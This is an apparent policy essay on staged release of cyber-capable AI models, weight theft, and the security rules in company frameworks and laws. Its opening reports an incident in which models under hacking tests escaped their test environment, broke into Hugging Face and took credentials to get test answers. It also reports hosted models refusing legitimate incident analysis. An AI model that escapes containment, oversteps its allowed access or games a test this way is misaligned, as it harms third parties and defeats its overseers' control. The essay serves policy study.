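On 9 July 2026, an AI agent began breaking into Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models and data. Over the attack, which lasted until 13 July, the agent collected login details and moved through several of the company's internal systems. The security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what it had done. They first tried leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator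 from an attacker.

The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this let the team finish in hours what would usually take days, without sending any stolen login details outside the company. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused "a large part of that work".

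OpenAI (2026) found that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the attack, and no weights had been stolen. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with reduced refusals and without the usual classifiers. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Victims of an attacker with stolen weights would be in much the same position as Hugging Face, facing a model that refuses nothing while their own tools refuse to help. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme only after the attack.

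The incident does not show that safeguards do more harm than good. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Its team also had the skill and computers to switch to GLM-5.2 during the emergency, which a small hospital would lack. One case also doesn't show how often hosted models refuse legitimate work, or how much slower the investigation would have been without an open-weight substitute. Commey points out that measuring this would take matched trials.

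GLM-5.2 was good enough for reading attack records, but that does not mean it can replace a withheld model for finding new flaws. Defenders without access to the withheld model have to rely on others to find and patch those flaws. The Mythos record suggests that direct access would mainly help defenders who maintain their own software and have the staff to fix it.

### What opening the model early would add

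Defenders without access are usually told that opening the model to everyone would also let in casual misusers, and that nobody could undo the release. Commey's result for a state that already has a substitute implies that a thief who already has the weights gains nothing from the release. The choice therefore depends on whether the new defenders would prevent more harm than the new misusers would cause.

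Commey also tested what happens if people need time to put a newly released model to use. In that case, immediate release of the weights with safeguards did better than a defender-first window only when defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers did. A newly admitted defender starts preparing to use the model after a thief who has had it for months has already finished.

A developer can withdraw hosted access, as Anthropic did when it disabled Fable 5 in June, but it cannot recall published weights. The reply is therefore a stronger argument against publishing the weights than against widening hosted access.

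A developer can also help excluded defenders without giving the public access. Commey suggests two ways to prepare for emergencies like the one at Hugging Face. Operators of critical infrastructure could keep an approved model on their own systems, or the developer could offer known responders an emergency mode with fewer refusals, limited to one case and followed by a review. The emergency mode fits a staged release better, because the weights stay with the developer. If the approved model were the restricted one, attackers could also try to steal it from any operator that kept a copy. But an attacker with a responder's stolen login might be able to use the emergency mode, and Commey would have developers test for that in advance.

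### The four purposes after a theft

Staging had four purposes: studying misuse, repairing flaws, adjusting safeguards and agreeing on norms. The table shows what remains of each when nobody notices the theft, when the developer detects it while the thief still keeps the copy private, and when the thief publishes the weights.

| Purpose | Secret theft | Detected theft, private copy | Published copy |
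|---|---|---|---|
| Study misuse | Survives, but researchers don't know that one attacker is already ahead of them | Survives, and researchers can concentrate on what this thief might do | Findings remain useful, but come too late to prevent early misuse |
| Repair flaws | Survives against everyone else; against the thief, only repairs that users install before an attack help | The same, but the developer can admit more defenders and start with likely targets | The head start is over for anyone who can run the file; each finished repair still helps |
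| Adjust safeguards | Survives for users of the hosted model; never affects the thief | The same | Survives only for people who can't or won't use the published copy |
| Agree on norms | Binds authorised users and other developers, but not the thief | The same, and governments can put pressure on a known thief | Can discourage companies from hosting the file, but can't recall copies |

A theft disrupts repairs most when it goes undetected, because the selected defenders believe they have months to work and may leave a difficult flaw until later. If they know about the theft, they can change the order of their work. For example, if the thief is a hostile state, they might fix one flaw in a water company's control system before ten flaws in a photo editor.

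Norms restrain only people who accept them or can be held to them. If authorised users agree to keep a flaw confidential, the thief can still exploit it the same day. Research on misuse, however, gives defenders knowledge they can use against anyone, including the thief. If researchers learn to recognise attacks written by a model, their method works equally well on attacks from a stolen copy.

If selected defenders have agreed to say nothing about a flaw until a patch is ready, they can't tell a hospital to disconnect the affected system in the meantime. That silence makes sense while attackers are unlikely to find the flaw themselves. After a theft, it may protect the attacker and may even hurt the members of the agreement, so the rules need an exception agreed in advance.

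Rules can still influence people other than the thief. A company that rents out AI chips may refuse to run a model it knows is stolen, and a business that wants to keep its customers is unlikely to buy a stolen model. These restraints matter most after the weights are published, when they can keep the weights inconvenient to use. They have little effect on a state with its own data centres.

### Holding, shortening or dropping the remaining stages

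After a theft, a developer can keep its release schedule, shorten the remaining stages or drop them. If it doesn't know about the theft, it will keep the schedule by default, and the excluded defenders will wait until the original date.

The Hugging Face incident suggests that a developer might be slow to discover that its weights have been stolen. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI's staff began to see signs that an agent had escaped only on the weekend of 18–19 July, according to a Reuters report that Forlini relays. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to have stolen credentials revoked. It learned that they had already been revoked and that its own models were the attackers. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, describes a report that OpenAI informed the company ten days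 after the attack. The models started in OpenAI's research environment and took thousands of actions, most of which failed. A thief who quietly copies the weights and runs them elsewhere would leave OpenAI much less to notice.

A developer may more often suspect a theft than be certain of one, perhaps because of an unexplained transfer of data or a tip from an intelligence agency. What it should do then depends on how much harm would result from acting on a false alarm. Suppose that opening the unrestricted model to everyone would let new defenders prevent 10 units of harm a month if an attacker has a copy, and none otherwise, while casual misusers would do 6 units of harm a month either way. Opening the model is then worthwhile only if the developer is more than 60% sure of the theft. Admitting another thousand vetted defenders might prevent 5 units if there was a theft and add 0.25 units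 of misuse either way, so a suspicion of just over 5% would be enough. These numbers are invented, but vetting does keep out most casual misusers, so it is reasonable to admit more vetted defenders on fairly weak evidence.

When the developer is sure of a theft, the choice depends mainly on how far the copy is likely to spread:

- **A state that hides its copy.** The developer has good reason to keep the public stage where it is, because other attackers still lack the model. Bringing forward access for vetted defenders, beginning with the state's likely targets, shortens the part of the schedule that now does harm.
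- **A criminal group.** The case for shortening is stronger, because the group is likely to attack soon and may sell copies. The developer can set the new dates by how fast defenders can use the model, since a date that leaves them no time to prepare mostly helps casual misusers.
- **A published copy.** Restricting which legitimate defenders get the full model now protects very little, so the developer can drop that stage. It can still keep safeguards on the version it offers the public, because many casual misusers will take whatever is easiest to use.

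Commey proposes that developers write down in advance what would make them reconsider a release decision. His examples include new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, and defenders' failure to deploy promised protections. A confirmed or strongly suspected theft belongs on the same list, and the first steps in response should be settled beforehand, because vetting a thousand organisations takes more than an afternoon.

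Whether to announce the theft is a separate decision. A public warning would let excluded defenders take precautions straight away. But under the timing model, it may also lead the thief to immediately use the flaws he has been saving, because he will expect defenders to find and close them. A developer could reduce that risk by admitting more defenders and privately warning the most likely targets a few days before telling everyone else. That delay helps only if the warnings stay private and the defenders can do something useful with the time. If the thief has already begun to attack, there is little to gain by waiting.

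## What company policies and laws say about release schedules and theft

A plan for theft would most naturally appear in the safety policies that leading AI companies publish, or in the laws built on them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates the 2026 rewrites of these policies, counted twelve companies that had them. The two rules that would matter most for a staged release are one that requires a stated level of weight security before a company trains, uses or releases a dangerous model, and one that changes the release schedule if somebody steals the weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have some version of the first rule, but none appears to have the second.

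### What the companies have promised

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its earliest policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without sufficient safety and security measures.

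A rewrite in February 2026 dropped that approach. The current version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its existing protections. It only recommends the tougher standard, "security roughly in line with RAND SL4", to the industry, for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons or could automate research in fields such as AI. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally, because if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

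None of the policy's four capability thresholds covers finding or exploiting software flaws, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025, partly because the biological threat it had in mind required large numbers of people to have an unguarded model. Anthropic reasoned that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than a theft. This argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, because one capable group with one copy could do serious damage.

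Anthropic's policy does not address how a theft would affect a release schedule. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but the commitment holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A competitor that stole the weights could end that lead and therefore the obligation to delay. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

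OpenAI's written policy is stricter. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets two thresholds for cyber ability. A model at the High threshold needs security controls during development, including encryption, strict limits on access and staff on call around the clock. The framework doesn't tie these controls to a class of attacker. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls such a model needs. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified them.

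Astra was a test of this rule. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability. It strengthened the protection of the weights and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in some training. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September. The protections in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) include encrypting checkpoints, the snapshots a company saves during training.

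In practice, "halt" meant stopping some work while other work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but on 18 August it was still promising the update. Its announcements list individual controls without specifying the class of attacker they should withstand. On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra could cause severe harm through malicious users or its own unauthorised actions, but didn't treat theft of the weights as a separate danger.

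OpenAI's framework has no rule for changing the release schedule after a theft. It lets the company speed up a safety review when a severe risk develops quickly. It also lets the company adjust its safeguards, under strict conditions, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. That clause would not clearly cover a thief who uses a copy in secret, because the thief is not a developer releasing a model. OpenAI's leaders could still choose to change the dates after a theft, but they are not required to.

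Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to version 3.1 on 17 April. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a new "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which extends RAND's level 2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to committing to a named RAND level. Google DeepMind (2025) also wrote that it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical capability level.

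A governing body within Google DeepMind must approve a safety case, a structured argument that severe risks are acceptably low, before general release, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. This requirement may not apply to an earlier release limited to selected defenders. The framework treats protecting the weights as essential, but it doesn't appear to require any change to the release schedule if they are stolen. ConductAtlas also criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

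### What the laws add

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit two sets of legal requirements, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). Both deal with weight security, but neither sets a release schedule.

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a company names the attackers it intends to withstand, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. It must then protect the model against them throughout the model's life, though it may phase in the measures as the model becomes more capable. The company therefore largely chooses how ambitious its security goal is.

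The code is also the clearest of these texts about theft. A company that learns of a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, has five days to send the EU's AI Office a first report. Filing the report doesn't change any release date, but the company must keep judging whether the model's risks are acceptable, and a theft could change that judgment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. The law can therefore make a company's own security promises enforceable, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security. Developers must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a state stole a model and quietly used it for spying, the theft would not meet that definition.

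Federal access to Astra before its release seems to have depended on OpenAI's cooperation. On 7 August, the company promised to work with government agencies on testing the model but gave no minimum period for the tests. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still urged governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release. The Commerce Department showed in June that it could interrupt access to Anthropic's hosted models, but such an order has no effect on a stolen copy.

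| Text | Weight security required beforehand | Effect of a theft on the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Existing protections; RAND level 4 is only an industry recommendation | Silent; one promise to delay may lapse if the company loses its lead |
| OpenAI, version 2, 15 April 2025 | High: controls during development. Critical: halt until standards exist | Silent; leaders may review the release |
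| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks; approved safety case before general release | None apparent |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Protection to match the attackers the company names, throughout the model's life | First report within five days; no set change of date |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The company's own published practices; no set level | Report within 15 days if the theft results in death or injury; no set change of date |
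| Federal testing of Astra, August 2026 | None announced | None announced |

Even where a law requires a company to report a theft, the report goes to an authority, so defenders waiting for the model may not hear about it unless the authority or the company decides to tell them.

### Securing the weights before the model is dangerous

A company could rely less on luck by forecasting when a model in training might become dangerous and putting the necessary protection in place before that training run begins. OpenAI strengthened its protection of Astra only after tests showed what the model could do. By then, snapshots from earlier in training had existed under the older controls, and encrypting them afterwards wouldn't have stopped anyone who already had a copy from using it.

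OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results. A security condition would fit well in these documents, though OpenAI was still writing the framework for them.

The main objection to tightening security based on forecasts is that forecasts are unreliable and security is expensive. A company that tightens its controls for every model that might be dangerous will slow down a lot of harmless work. OpenAI wrote that its August changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic's worry about acting alone also applies, because a competitor that skips these controls may get ahead.

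That worry is a more convincing argument against pausing than against securing weights. A company can build secure facilities while training continues elsewhere, and it benefits directly if nobody steals its most valuable product. Companies should be able to get further with this rule than with a unilateral pause if they start early enough.

### Earlier access, and stages tied to patches

The sooner defenders get access after training, the less time a thief has to get the model first. OpenAI announced Astra's possible Critical ability on 7 August, and Axios reported its release to the first organisations in the company's Daybreak Access programme on 3 September, 27 days later. If theft came at a constant rate, with an average wait of three months, the chance of a theft within 27 days would be 26%.

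But OpenAI used those weeks to test safeguards and strengthen its systems. An unfinished model given to defenders may not stay within its limits, and every early user is another possible source of a leak. A developer could itself scan important software, as Anthropic does with open-source programs, and start on repairs as soon as the model is ready without giving outsiders access.

A different proposal would replace fixed dates with milestones. The public stage would begin once users had installed patches for an agreed share of the serious flaws, so the head start would last until defenders had the protection it was meant to provide. After a theft, the record of installed patches would still show which repairs were finished and where defenders remained exposed.

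The milestone might never be reached. At Glasswing's pace of reporting and repair between May and November, the share of reported flaws that had been patched would level off at around 15%. A rule that required half of them to be patched first would therefore delay public release indefinitely, while the risk of theft continued and competitors caught up.

A better rule would use a fixed group of flaws, such as the serious ones found in the first month, and set a deadline for the next stage. Someone other than the developer should count the flaws, because a company in a hurry could reach its target sooner by reporting fewer. Someone would also have to start measuring how many users install the patches. Until then, a milestone could count only published patches, which is a weaker measure of protection.

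### Deciding in advance what a theft triggers

Commey proposes writing down what would reopen a release decision, which could fill the gap in the company policies. A theft clause would name who can declare a theft suspected or confirmed, and set out the steps that follow in each case. If a suspicion is well founded, the developer might give access to defenders it had already vetted. If the theft is confirmed, it could warn likely targets and review the public release date within, for example, five days, which is also when its first report to the EU would be due.

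The main objection to publishing a trigger is that people could exploit it. If a confirmed theft automatically brought forward the public release, an activist who wanted the model made public would have an extra reason to steal it, and a competitor might try to fake a theft to force the early release. September's advertisement for Mistral's source code showed how easily someone can create the impression of a new breach.

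For this reason, developers can admit more vetted defenders automatically while still using judgement to set the public release date. They could also give regulators the detailed plan and publish only an outline.

Staff need to practise the plan. When OpenAI rewrote its policy in 2025, it gave safety drills a lower priority than continuously testing its safeguards with simulated attacks. Such tests may reveal a weakness before a thief finds it, but they don't prepare staff to contact hundreds of hospitals and software suppliers in a weekend.

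### Wider access for vetted defenders

In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposed "differential access" to AI models with cyber abilities. Developers would promote access to lower-risk abilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default. Developers would give defenders priority at every level, including the most restrictive, so that they could prepare for attackers who obtained similar abilities.

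The proposal suits a world where models can be stolen, because it doesn't depend on keeping the model from attackers for long. If somebody steals a model that two thousand vetted organisations already use, far fewer defenders will lack it than if only fifty used it. In October, OpenAI made a related argument that relies only on defenders having a temporary advantage. It described the present as a "defender's window" in which to strengthen protections before advanced offensive abilities spread.

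Wider access leads to more vetting mistakes and more stolen logins. Vetting also favours organisations with the staff to apply. Even a generous programme will block some useful work, as OpenAI acknowledged about its limits on Astra in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Scanning tools like the one Anthropic runs with Mythos 5 can reach some of the organisations that vetting leaves out.

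### Stages that end in publication

Some developers plan from the start to let everyone download the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists staged deployment as one way to make this safer. The developer first offers partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and changes its safeguards or release plans before releasing the weights. It can also reverse a mistake while it hosts the model. OpenAI, for example, restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025 after an update made the model excessively flattering.

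Someone who steals the weights during the hosted stage gets them before the planned release, as happened when Llama 3.1 leaked a day early. The theft does the most damage if the developer would have discovered in the remaining time that the model was too dangerous to publish.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes making each step towards open weights depend on evidence of safety. It objects to the fact that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. A tiered release therefore protects the public only until a less cautious developer publishes a similar model, which would end that protection much as theft of the weights would.

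Preparing for publication can still help against theft, because the developer has to build protection into the weights. One method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that some researchers greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats by filtering, in one case using less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Another team found filtering ineffective for one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

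Any protection this method gives stays with a stolen copy, unlike an external filter. The method may not suit models meant to find software flaws, since attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues also warn that enough retraining can undo the safeguards of any model, so the method delays a thief by making the work harder.

### Could better security encourage a race?

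All the proposals work better if theft is slow, but some people worry that stronger weight security would encourage companies and states to race. If rivals can easily steal the winner's model, the winner's lead is short and does them little harm. Better security makes the lead last longer, which gives companies and states more reason to want to win and to fear losing, especially states that see AI as a source of military power.

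The effect could be large. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals. If the average lag before theft rises from three months to three years, the time the developer can expect to have the model to itself more than doubles, from 2.6 months to 5.5 months.

The same security also makes delay less risky. With it, that developer has a 95% chance of completing two months of repairs and testing without a theft before it goes further, up from 51%. A developer that expects to lose its model soon has a reason to use it quickly. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is clearly ahead would also mean little if a competitor could erase that lead in a week by stealing the model.

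Which effect is stronger depends on what leaders do with a secure lead, and nobody has measured that. Companies already race for customers, and competitors tend to match a model within months without stealing it, so poor security is unlikely to remove much of the pressure to race. But it would let thieves take models from the developers most willing to wait. The racing argument better supports combining security with agreements between rivals than keeping security weak. Anthropic suggests that developers bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. They would still need protection from everyone outside the regime.
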